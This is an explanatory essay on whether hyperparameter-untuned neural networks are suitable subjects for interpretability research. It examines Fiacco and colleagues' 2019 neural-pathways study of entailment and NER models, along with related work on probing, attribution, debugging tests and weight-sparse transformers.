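# Whether models not tuned for peak performance are fit subjects for interpretability research

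## What tuning is, and what an interpretability study claims

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained machine learning model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Each study needs a model to examine, called its subject model, and the researchers must decide how good that model has to be. Engineers who want a model for use normally put a lot of work into raising its score, but interpretability researchers often skip that work. In *Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways* (2019), Fiacco, Choudhary and Rosé examined four models for two language tasks and stated that they had not tuned them for the highest performance, since the models were simply there to be interpreted. Whether that is a good reason depends on what tuning does to a model and what an interpretability study claims to have found.

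### Training and tuning

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random values. The training program runs a batch of labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

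Before training begins, people have to set some numbers, called hyperparameters: the size of each shift (the learning rate), the number of units in a layer, the number of epochs, and the share of units that the program switches off at random during a step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them (dropout). Tuning is the search for good values, mostly by trial. People train the network with one combination, score it on a development set of labelled examples kept out of training, try other combinations, and keep whichever scores best. An untuned model is one for which nobody ran this search, and its settings are typically a software library's defaults or values copied from an earlier paper.

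*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) reports in full a hyperparameter search for the decomposable attention model, a small network for textual entailment that is also one of the four in the 2019 study. The search tested 100 random combinations, with learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.1 and hidden layers of 64 to 512 units. The best combination had a learning rate of 0.009 and reached 82.7% accuracy on the development data. Each run took under six minutes, so the whole search took about nine and a half hours of computing. Trying every combination instead of a random sample quickly becomes impractical. Potts, in the lecture slides *Methods and metrics*, gives an example with three hyperparameters that have five, ten and two possible values. There are 100 combinations, and scoring each by five-fold cross-validation (five runs, each with a different fifth of the data held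 out) takes 500 runs.

Tuning is therefore a matter of degree. If a share p of all combinations scores no higher than some value, the best of n random draws scores no higher than that value with probability pⁿ, because all n draws must do so. Suppose that a third of the combinations for some network score 70, a third 75 and a third 80. One draw gives 75 on average, and the best of five gives 79.3. Further draws can add at most 0.7 to that average. A reader therefore learns little from the word "tuned" without the number of trials, but Dodge and colleagues found that only 10% of fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference reported it.

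When researchers choose the best of 100 runs by development score, that score overestimates how good the chosen model is, because part of its lead over the others is luck with those particular development examples. Researchers therefore keep a third set of examples, the test set, out of the search and score the chosen model on it at the end. If nobody selected a model by its development score, that score doesn't have this bias and is about as accurate as a test score would be.

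### Two tasks and how they are scored

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard English data for it in 2019 was MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of speech and writing, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). One pair begins "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and continues "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The correct label is neutral, because lacto-vegetarians do eat dairy but nothing in the first sentence indicates that cheese is the reason. Of the four annotators who checked the pair, one chose entailment. Across the corpus, individual annotators agree with the final label 88.7% of the time. The corpus has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 for development and 20,000 for testing.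 The public test pairs have no labels, so anyone who wants a test score has to submit predictions.

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of marking which words in a text name people, organisations, places and the like. In the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", a correct system marks "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location. The example comes from *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, who ran the competition that gave the usual data set its name. The English part of the data set consists of Reuters news stories from 1996. A fourth category covers miscellaneous names, such as the 1000 Lakes Rally. The organisers separated the development data from the test data to stop competitors from tuning their systems to the test data.

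Most words in a news story are not names, so a system that marked nothing would still be right about most words. NER researchers therefore score with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the marked names that are correct, and recall is the share of the names in the text that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The English development set contains 5,942 names. A system that marks 5,000 names and gets 4,500 of them right has a precision of 4,500/5,000, or 90.0%, a recall of 4,500/5,942, or 75.7%, and an F1 of 82.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A system that marked only one name, correctly, would have perfect precision and an F1 of 0.03, whereas the ordinary average would be about 50. Only exact matches count, so a system that marks "Lakes Rally" instead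 of "1000 Lakes Rally" has both marked a wrong name and missed a right one.

Williams and colleagues measure entailment performance by accuracy, the share of pairs labeled correctly. Fiacco and colleagues report F1 for both tasks, so their entailment figures are not strictly comparable with those in the MultiNLI paper.

### Ways in which a model falls short

A low score can have several unrelated causes. The hyperparameters may be poor. For example, a learning rate that is too high makes each step overshoot, and one that is too low barely changes the network. Training may have stopped too early, or run so long that the network overfits, meaning it memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Overfitting shows as a training score that rises while the development score falls. There may be too little data, or the wrong kind. The architecture (the design of the network) may also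 be too small or too old for the task.

The MultiNLI results illustrate how much the last two can matter. A model that adds up the vectors for the words in each sentence reached 64.8% on test pairs from the genres in its training data. ESIM, close to the best entailment design of its day, reached 72.3% with the same training data, probably more because of its architecture than its settings. The same ESIM model scored only 60.7% on an older corpus of sentences about photographs. When Williams and colleagues added pairs from that corpus to the training data, the figure rose to 79.7%. Tuning the learning rate seems very unlikely to have produced that 19-point gain.

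Length of training is a separate matter. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new copies of BERT, a language model that hundreds of interpretability papers have examined. Neither one million nor two million training steps reproduced the original exactly. The team chose two million, assuming that "higher-performing models are more interesting objects of study". They kept the original learning rate, so their choice bears on how long to train a subject model but has little bearing on whether to search for its settings. Some failures are due to bad luck with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance elements. Potts reports a small network that learned a simple logical function in eight runs out of ten.

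Strictly, "not tuned" means only that nobody searched over the model's hyperparameters, which may still be good because defaults sometimes are. The number of epochs, the dropout rate and the width of a layer are all hyperparameters, so a search will often fix overfitting or training that stopped too early, and may lead to a larger network. It cannot supply missing data or replace an outdated design. People arguing about which models to study easily confuse these causes of poor performance. They may take an experiment on half-trained networks as evidence against using untuned ones, or a useful finding from a small, old network as evidence for using them, although neither experiment varied the tuning.

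### Probes and attributions

Probing is one of two families of methods that come up repeatedly in this debate. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network trained to judge the sentiment of a text. The researcher freezes the network, runs sentences through it, and trains a probe to predict from the activations at one layer whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer carries information about parts of speech, though nobody trained the network to provide it. A high score can be hard to interpret, because probes do better than one might expect even on networks with random parameters, and a flexible probe can memorise the answer for each word. One safeguard is selectivity,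 the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on labels assigned at random. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 75% on the random ones has a selectivity of 15 points. Even then, as Belinkov stresses, the probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it in its predictions.

An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, such as which words pushed an entailment model towards "contradiction". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also applies the term to training examples and network components, but the dispute over subject models mostly concerns inputs. There are many competing methods and no consensus on what the score should mean, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute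 Features?*. One popular method uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the input's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in expected output when a given feature is added. In a linear model with unrelated features, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from its average. If the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature averages zero and the input is (1, 1, 1), the attributions are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, the difference between this output and the average one.

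### What a finding is about

Suppose a researcher applies such methods to an NER network and concludes that capital letters matter. That conclusion could be about any of four targets.

| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| This trained model | "This network marks a word as a name largely because it has a capital letter." |
| Its architecture | "Networks of this design come to rely on capital letters, whatever seed they start from." |
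| The task and data | "In English news stories, a capital letter is good evidence of a name." |
| The method | "This attribution method picks out the capital letters when a network relies on them." |

Any of these sentences can be true while another is false. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows the terms "idiographic", for research that describes a single case, and "nomothetic", for research that looks for what holds across cases. The first row is idiographic and the second is nomothetic. His experiment shows that one part of a finding can hold across cases while another does not. He examined nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, looking for attention heads (components that weight the earlier words in a text) that concentrate on the word just before. Such heads appeared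 after roughly 1,000 training steps across seeds and sizes, but their position in the network varied much more.

Sellam and colleagues similarly distinguish an artifact, the one network a researcher happened to test, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. Their 25 copies of BERT help researchers generalise from the artifact to the procedure. But the copies share one set of hyperparameters, so comparing them can show what changes with the seed but not what would change with tuning.

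Explaining a model can give a different answer from explaining the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model to health-survey records, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so one way of computing Shapley values gave it no credit. Another way, which accounts for correlations between features in the population, gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model did use. Both answers are defensible. The first kind of attribution is more useful to a loan applicant whom a bank has turned down, because she wants to know about the bank's model. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug's action on leukaemia cares little about the particular model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000,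 the second kind recovered more of the 40. The distinction is still in use. The method in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) can only aim to be true to the data, because it estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, without access to the model.

To test an interpretability method, researchers want a model for which they already know the right answer. Zhou and colleagues get one by altering the data set so that they can tell which features a network must be using. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further and uses networks designed by hand, partly because a network with 100% accuracy may still not have learned the rule that produced the labels. By its definition, a method is faithful for a class of models only if it passes on every model in the class. A single failure therefore refutes a claim of faithfulness, even if the network it occurs on performs poorly, as long as that network belongs to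 the class.

Much of the dispute over untuned subject models depends on which of these targets people have in mind. A statement about one network can be true whatever the network's score, but a statement about the task seems to require a network that has learned the task. One view is that any trained model will do, because the job of interpretation is to describe what the model has learned, well or badly. A second is that researchers should tune the model before interpreting it, because, as *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) points out, an interpretation can go wrong when the model fits the data poorly (low predictive accuracy) as well as when the method misdescribes the model (low descriptive accuracy). A third is that the development score is the wrong test, because a model can score well by using a shortcut, such as answering "entailment" whenever two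 sentences share most of their words.

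## A study of four untuned models for entailment and named-entity recognition

Fiacco and colleagues presented their study at the July 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Florence. They mainly aimed to introduce a method for describing what a network has learned and for comparing networks of different designs. They tried the method on two entailment models and two NER models. Their conclusions range from how one network treats the word "van" in surnames to whether models can learn entailment at all from the standard entailment data.

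### The pathways method

A network's knowledge is usually spread over many neurons, and a single neuron may take part in many functions. Fiacco and colleagues therefore look for groups of neurons that become active together, which they call neural pathways. The method requires a fully trained network and does not change it.

Fiacco and colleagues begin by running a set of examples through the network and recording the activations in a matrix, with one row per example and one column per neuron. Researchers can choose which neurons to include. For the entailment models, they took each sentence's representation just before the final classification step. For the NER models, they took neurons from several layers: the word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), the output of the component that processes a word's letters, and the output of the component that processes the whole sentence.

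Principal component analysis then reduces the columns to a smaller number of pathways. It finds the weighted sum of the neurons that varies most from example to example, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each of these sums is a pathway, and a neuron's weight in the sum is its loading. For two neurons with the same variance, a single pathway covers 90% of their total variance if their correlation is 0.8, but only 50% if they are uncorrelated. A network whose neurons rise and fall together therefore needs few pathways. Fiacco and colleagues kept enough pathways to cover about 75% of the variance in each model, a figure they describe as arbitrary.

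The next step is to correlate each pathway's activity with the model's behaviour. For entailment, the behaviour is the model's predicted label. For NER, it is whether the two models disagree about a word, coded as 1 if they do and 0 if they don't.

This shows which pathways matter but not what they do, so Fiacco and colleagues also train linear probes. Each probe is a logistic regression that predicts one piece of task knowledge, such as whether a word contains a capital letter, from all the recorded neurons. They chose logistic regression because a more elaborate probe would itself be hard to interpret. The probe's weights indicate which neurons the information comes from.

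Finally, they compare the probe's weights with each pathway's loadings, using Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose four neurons have loadings of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in some pathway, and weights of 2.1, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.6 in a probe for negation. The two rankings differ only in the order of the last two neurons, and the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (0² + 0² + 1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

Fiacco and colleagues would take a value this high as a sign that the pathway detects negation. If the pathway's activity also correlates with the predictions, they would infer that the model uses negation.

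A low value is harder to interpret, because loadings describe how neurons vary together, while a probe's weights describe how best to isolate one signal. A probe may give a neuron a negative weight just to cancel noise it shares with another neuron in the same pathway. A later version of the method avoids comparing loadings with probe weights. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, applied it to models that score student essays, and correlated the activity of groups of neurons directly with features of the essays. They also replaced principal component analysis with independent component analysis, because principal components need not be independent of each other, and raised the share of variance from 75% to 95%.

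### The four models

The two entailment models combine the sentences in a pair at different points. The BiLSTM (bidirectional LSTM) encoder uses two long short-term memory networks, one running forwards through each sentence and the other backwards. Each network processes the sentence word by word and updates a running summary of it. The encoder produces a separate vector for each sentence, and the classifier works from the two vectors.

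The decomposable attention model matches up words before it summarises anything. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, give the example of a sentence about Bob, who cannot sleep because of a thunderstorm, followed by "Bob is awake". It is enough to match "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". For each word vector aᵢ in one sentence, the model computes a weighted average βᵢ of the word vectors bⱼ in the other:

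βᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ) and eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

The model learns which words to match by training F, a small network. A second small network compares each word with its match and outputs a vector. The model adds up these vectors for each sentence, and a final classifier uses the two sums to predict the label. The basic version ignores word order.

One of the NER models follows the design in *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (Ma and Hovy, 2016). A convolutional network (CNN) passes over the letters of each word, a few at a time, and picks up patterns such as prefixes and suffixes. The model joins the CNN's output to the word's embedding, and a BiLSTM processes the resulting sequence for the whole sentence. A conditional random field (CRF) then selects the best sequence of tags, so that, for example, the tag for the middle of an organisation's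 name never follows the tag for the middle of a person's. The other NER model is the same except that it uses a BiLSTM instead of a CNN to process the letters.

| Task | Model | Development F1 | Pathways | Variance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | BiLSTM encoder | 57.4 | 175 | 76.5% |
| Entailment | Decomposable attention | 72.8 | 15 | 76.9% |
| NER | BiLSTM-BiLSTM-CRF | 83.7 | 35 | 75.1% |
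| NER | CNN-BiLSTM-CRF | 94.4 | 40 | 74.5% |

Fiacco and colleagues discuss these scores in only one sentence, where they write that the untuned models "are simply the subject of the interpretation techniques", but that their relative performance "provides some context for further analysis". They give one score per model and do not list their settings.

The four models are not equally weak. The CNN-BiLSTM-CRF is very close to the 94.74 that Ma and Hovy reached on the development set after a random search. The other NER model scores 10.7 points lower, although only its character-level component differs, and the two entailment models are 15.4 points apart. The designs may explain some or all of each gap, but the settings may also have suited one model better than the other. *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (Ganesh and Reddy, 2025), a reproduction of Ma and Hovy's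 work, reports that the NER design is sensitive to learning rate and dropout. Relative performance is useful context only if one knows which explanation is right, and one can't tell that from a single score for each untuned model.

### Findings on entailment

The entailment models differ most in their number of pathways, 15 against 175. Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the decomposable attention model's representation has much more "internal coherence". Some of this may come from the model's design rather than from what it learned. The model adds up one vector per word, and if those vectors have no negative entries, as is usual with the type of unit Parikh and colleagues used, longer sentences increase all the sums together. A few pathways would then account for much of the variance.

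Pathway counts also depend on how many examples the researchers analyse. For one essay-scoring model in the 2023 study, the analysis found 119 components when run on 407 essays and 66 when run on 144. This shouldn't affect the entailment comparison as long as both models processed the same sentence pairs, but the count of 15 can't be interpreted on its own.

Three pathways in the decomposable attention model had a correlation above 0.25 with its predictions. In the BiLSTM encoder, 14 pathways correlated with the predictions, but none above 0.2. Fiacco and colleagues infer that single pathways are more informative about the decomposable attention model than about the BiLSTM encoder. However, a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in a model's predictions.

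For the probes they used a stress test from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), a collection of sentence pairs generated automatically to expose particular weaknesses in entailment models. (Rosé is an author of both papers.) Each probe predicted from the activations whether a pair belonged to a given category. Six of the nine categories are below. The other three also consist of spelling errors, and the probes scored between 0.47 and 0.62 on them.

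| Category | How the pairs are made | Decomposable attention, probe F1 | BiLSTM encoder, probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | A sentence and a copy with one word replaced by its opposite | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Length difference | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
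| Numeric | Sentences from algebra problems, with quantities changed | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Content-word swap | A noun or adjective misspelt in the second sentence | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Most of the high scores are easy to explain, because a probe can recognise the negation, word-overlap and length-difference pairs by their added phrases, without any information about the reasoning the pairs require. Fiacco and colleagues acknowledge that the stress test has limitations, and cite *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), in which Liu, Schwartz and Smith found, for example, that three simple rules label more than 80% of the numerical pairs correctly.

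Fiacco and colleagues put more weight on the two categories where the models differ most, antonyms and content-word swaps. They say that both relate to word meaning, and that the decomposable attention model "may be storing more information about meaning than the BiLSTM encoder". This is doubtful for content-word swaps, because the category consists of misspelt words, which Naik and colleagues expect most models to treat as unknown. The difference between 0.69 and 0.47 probably depends more on how each model handles unknown words than on the information it stores about nouns and adjectives.

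The antonym scores are all well above chance. Antonym pairs make up less than 5% of the stress test, so a probe that put every pair in that category would have an F1 below 0.1, and even the BiLSTM encoder reached 0.38. But the two sentences in an antonym pair are also identical except for one word. The decomposable attention model compares matched words before the point where Fiacco and colleagues recorded its activations, so those activations can reflect that all the words but one match. The BiLSTM encoder produces its two sentence vectors separately, and no weighted sum of their entries can measure how similar they are. A linear probe might therefore do badly on the BiLSTM encoder even if its vectors held a lot of information about meaning.

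A high probe score also does not mean that the model handles antonyms correctly. Parikh and colleagues' tuned version of the decomposable attention model labelled the pair "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" and "The woman has her eyes open" as entailment, according to their error analysis. Fiacco and colleagues do not report how often their two models label the antonym pairs correctly.

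The rank correlations between probes and pathways were low. The highest for entailment was 0.29, for the numeric category in the decomposable attention model. The correlations for antonyms were 0.19 in that model and 0.10 in the BiLSTM encoder. Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the information the probes found is probably a by-product of some other function. They suggest the model may be "cheating" by relying on a shortcut. They also suggest that "if many models demonstrate this behavior, the task or dataset may be insufficient" to make networks learn what the task's creators intended.

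### Findings on named-entity recognition

The NER probes tested for surface features of words, such as capital letters, digits, hyphens and part of speech. Thirteen of the 50 features had a probe F1 of about 0.90 or more, and the two models had nearly the same scores on these. Both scored 0.98 for capital letters and 1.00 for words in title case. The larger differences were mostly in features that the probes detected poorly in both models. Plural nouns, for instance, scored 0.24 in the CNN-BiLSTM-CRF and 0.41 in the BiLSTM-BiLSTM-CRF, while closing brackets scored 0.58 and 0.38.

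Fiacco and colleagues conclude that both models learned the surface features from the data and that something else causes the differences in their output. This is plausible, since the scores for surface features can't explain a 10.7-point gap in F1. But the recorded neurons include the word embeddings, which in both models started as vectors that other researchers had trained on a much larger body of text. Some of the agreement on parts of speech may come from those vectors.

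Fiacco and colleagues also describe a pathway in the CNN-BiLSTM-CRF that combines neurons from the CNN and the LSTMs and covers a large share of the variance. It is typically active on words with capital letters, but also on "van" and "de", which are often lowercase parts of names. The researchers infer that the network memorised these words as exceptions to a rule about capitals. They found no such pathway in the BiLSTM-BiLSTM-CRF.

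The network may have memorised the word "van", or it may be using the context. In a name such as "Ludwig van Beethoven", "van" has a capitalised word on each side, and the sentence-level LSTM carries information about neighbouring words. Running the network on a sentence about a delivery van would help distinguish the two explanations. If the pathway is active there too, the network has probably memorised the word. Otherwise, it is probably using the context.

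### Which conclusions the remark on tuning covers

The claim about the capitals pathway is about one trained model. Other settings might have produced a network without this pathway, but that wouldn't make the description of this network false. For this type of claim, it is enough to answer that the model is the subject of the interpretation. The doubt about "van" and "de" doesn't depend on tuning either, because further tests on the same network could resolve it.

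The remark also suits the paper's main purpose of demonstrating a method. Two LSTM-based taggers and two quite different entailment models are enough to show that researchers can apply the method to networks with different structures. These models don't establish that its output is correct, because none of the four came with a known answer to check against. Fiacco and colleagues argue instead that their conclusions resemble those of more specialised studies of entailment.

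It is less clear whether the remark covers the statement that the decomposable attention model may store more about meaning than the BiLSTM encoder. If the statement is only about the two networks that Fiacco and colleagues trained, the remark covers it as well as it covers the capitals pathway. But they introduce the method as a way to compare architectures and explain differences in their performance. If the statement is about architectures, each network represents a whole design, and one of them has an F1 of 57.4 on a task where Naik and colleagues report 70.2% accuracy for a simple BiLSTM. A BiLSTM encoder trained with a better learning rate or for more epochs might have had a higher antonym score, or fewer pathways, or neither. The fact that the models were trained only to be interpreted gives no reason to expect one result over another. The same applies to the claim that something other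 than surface features separates the two NER designs.

The remark helps least with the suggestion about the task itself, that the entailment data may be insufficient. That suggestion infers a fault in the data from what the networks failed to learn, which works only if they could have learned more from better data. Poor settings could also explain the failure, and tuning is the usual way to rule them out. Fiacco and colleagues do add the condition that many models must behave in the same way. However, many badly configured models could all fall short for the same reason, so the condition would need to specify well-trained ones. The suggestion may still be right. They cite three studies from 2018 that had already found faults in entailment data or in the models trained on it, and those findings don't depend on the settings used in 2019.

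## The view that any trained model is a fit subject

### Correct descriptions of bad models

A network that mislabels half of its test examples still computes its outputs in some definite way, and a description of that computation can be correct.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, give an example of a model that has learned nothing useful. They generated 20 features and a target as independent random numbers, so no feature could help predict the target. They trained XGBoost, which predicts by adding up many small decision trees, with its default settings. The best possible model for such data always predicts the average target value, but the training set was small and XGBoost overfitted.

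Molnar and colleagues measured the importance of each feature in two ways. For permutation feature importance, they recorded the model's error on test data, shuffled one feature's values among the examples, and recorded the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance. For SHAP importance, they computed each feature's Shapley value for many examples and averaged the absolute values, without using the correct answers. SHAP identified the features that the model was using, whereas permutation importance rated every feature as irrelevant.

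A smaller case shows why the two differ. Suppose that a feature x and a target y are unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, and that an overfitted model predicts 0.5 + 0.2(x − 0.5). Predicting 0.5 every time would give a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.0833. The model does slightly worse, because x adds variation that has nothing to do with y:

1/12 + 0.2² × 1/12 = 0.0867

Shuffling x replaces one irrelevant number with another, so the expected error stays at 0.0867 and the permutation importance is zero. The Shapley value of x is 0.2(x − 0.5), which has an average size of 0.05. Both answers are correct, since x changes the predictions but doesn't improve them. Molnar and colleagues consider permutation importance on test data misleading for a researcher who wants to know what the model relies on.

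Even an untuned model that predicts worse than a constant has a correct interpretation, and a standard method can find it. But that interpretation may not be worth having. Loan applicants would want it if their bank used such a model, but nobody uses most research networks for anything. The features this model relies on most are also an accident of its training sample, and a new sample of the same noise would probably give a different ranking. Researchers usually want to learn something that holds beyond one sample, and Molnar and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions about the data from a model that generalises badly.

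### Networks for demonstrating a method

A paper that introduces an interpretation method has a different reason for using untuned models. Fiacco and colleagues write that they are not presenting state-of-the-art performance but "a new method to understand and compare neural models". A method meant for all networks should work on mediocre ones too. Demonstrating it on every network from a hyperparameter search, good and bad, may even be more convincing than demonstrating it on only the best one.

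However, a method that works on weak networks may fail on strong ones, because strong networks may contain features that weak ones lack. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, presents a small language model as a testbed for interpretability methods. The model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. Its neurons respond to surface patterns of grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. According to the paper, a model of this size cannot represent features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or connections across long stretches of text. Even if a method does well on this testbed, researchers will not know whether it can handle such features.

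This limit comes from the model's size and training data, so a better learning rate would not remove it. A large network with mediocre settings might be a harder test for a new method than a small, carefully tuned one. The objection applies to untuned networks as such only if poor settings also remove features that the method will have to handle in other networks.

### Faulty models and debugging

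Some interpretability work is intended for faulty models. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), a paper advising researchers who work on explanations, describes how developers can debug a model by using explanations of its decisions to find flaws or biases in the algorithm or the training data, which they then fix. They do this during development, so they can't require the model to perform well already.

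In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether attributions are useful for debugging models. They planted four kinds of fault and examined the output of up to 15 attribution methods for each. Most of these methods produce a heat map over an image.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | They put all birds against a sky and all dogs against a bamboo forest | The heat maps highlighted the background |
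| Wrong labels | They flipped 10% of the training labels | An image's heat map looked similar whether its training label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | They reset the layers of a trained network to starting values, from the top layer down | The heat maps from several methods hardly changed |
| Wrong kind of input | They gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, animals or general photographs | The heat maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothes, but for most methods the ranking of pixels was very different |

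The background test worked best. The network trained on these images reached 97% accuracy at telling sky from bamboo in pictures without animals, so Adebayo and colleagues knew it had learned the backgrounds. They compared the heat maps with an ideal one that gave all the credit to the background. Identical images would score 1, and a random heat map would score almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient standard, which allowed the network to respond to some parts of the background more than others, every method scored at least 0.78.

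The lost-weights test is also relevant to the argument that weak models have correct interpretations. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that failed the test, gave much the same heat map whatever the weights in the upper layers were, so its output can't be a good description of what those layers do. A bad network may therefore have a correct interpretation that the researcher's method can't find.

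Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with two of the methods and 3 with the third. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. They rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because its predictions were wrong and only slightly because of the heat maps.

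These experiments are a good reason to study faulty models, but the models in them are quite unlike an untuned network. The basic bird-and-dog classifier had a test accuracy of 94%. Adebayo and colleagues added one known fault at a time, never poor hyperparameters, and in the tests of labels and lost weights they compared the heat maps with those from a network without the fault. An untuned network may have several problems at once, such as too high a learning rate and too few epochs, and the researcher may not know about any of them. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not capture faults with several causes. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also cautions that results from current debugging tests might not transfer to real-world situations. A researcher who wanted to use an untuned network in this kind of experiment would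 need a tuned copy for comparison.

### Giving up performance for clarity

A weaker model can also be easier to understand. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, nearly every connection between neurons has a nonzero weight, and most neurons seem to do several jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They kept fewer weights as the first half of training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

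To measure how interpretable a model was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for a small set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. These nodes and the connections between them are the task's circuit. The fewer connections the circuits had, the more interpretable the researchers considered the model.

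At the same loss on the training corpus, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

The comparison at equal loss leaves out computing power, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of parameters but kept the same number of nonzero ones, both the predictions and the circuits improved. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, though, and *Understanding AI from the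 Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

This is probably the best argument for studying models that fall short of peak performance, but it doesn't justify skipping tuning. Gao and colleagues searched for a good learning rate in every experiment. Without that search, they could not have told how much of the loss in performance was due to sparsity and how much to bad settings. But they also found that training on more data improved the models' predictions while generally making the circuits larger, which suggests that the settings with the best score are not always the best for interpretation.

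A small circuit is useful only if it reflects how the model works. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages performance on the task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models of simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning program could also find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. Drori made up a task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about ten nodes.

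In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by wrongly choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender sentences. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori's version of the method also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful.

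### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Even a faithful circuit would be of limited interest if it applied only to a model built to be easy to read. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link sparse models to dense ones with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, along with simple maps that translate activations between the two, in both directions, at every stage. A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model, translate the change, and apply it to the dense model. In one test, they changed the node that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double opening mark with a single one. The other test concerned when a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was in the expected direction but weaker. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

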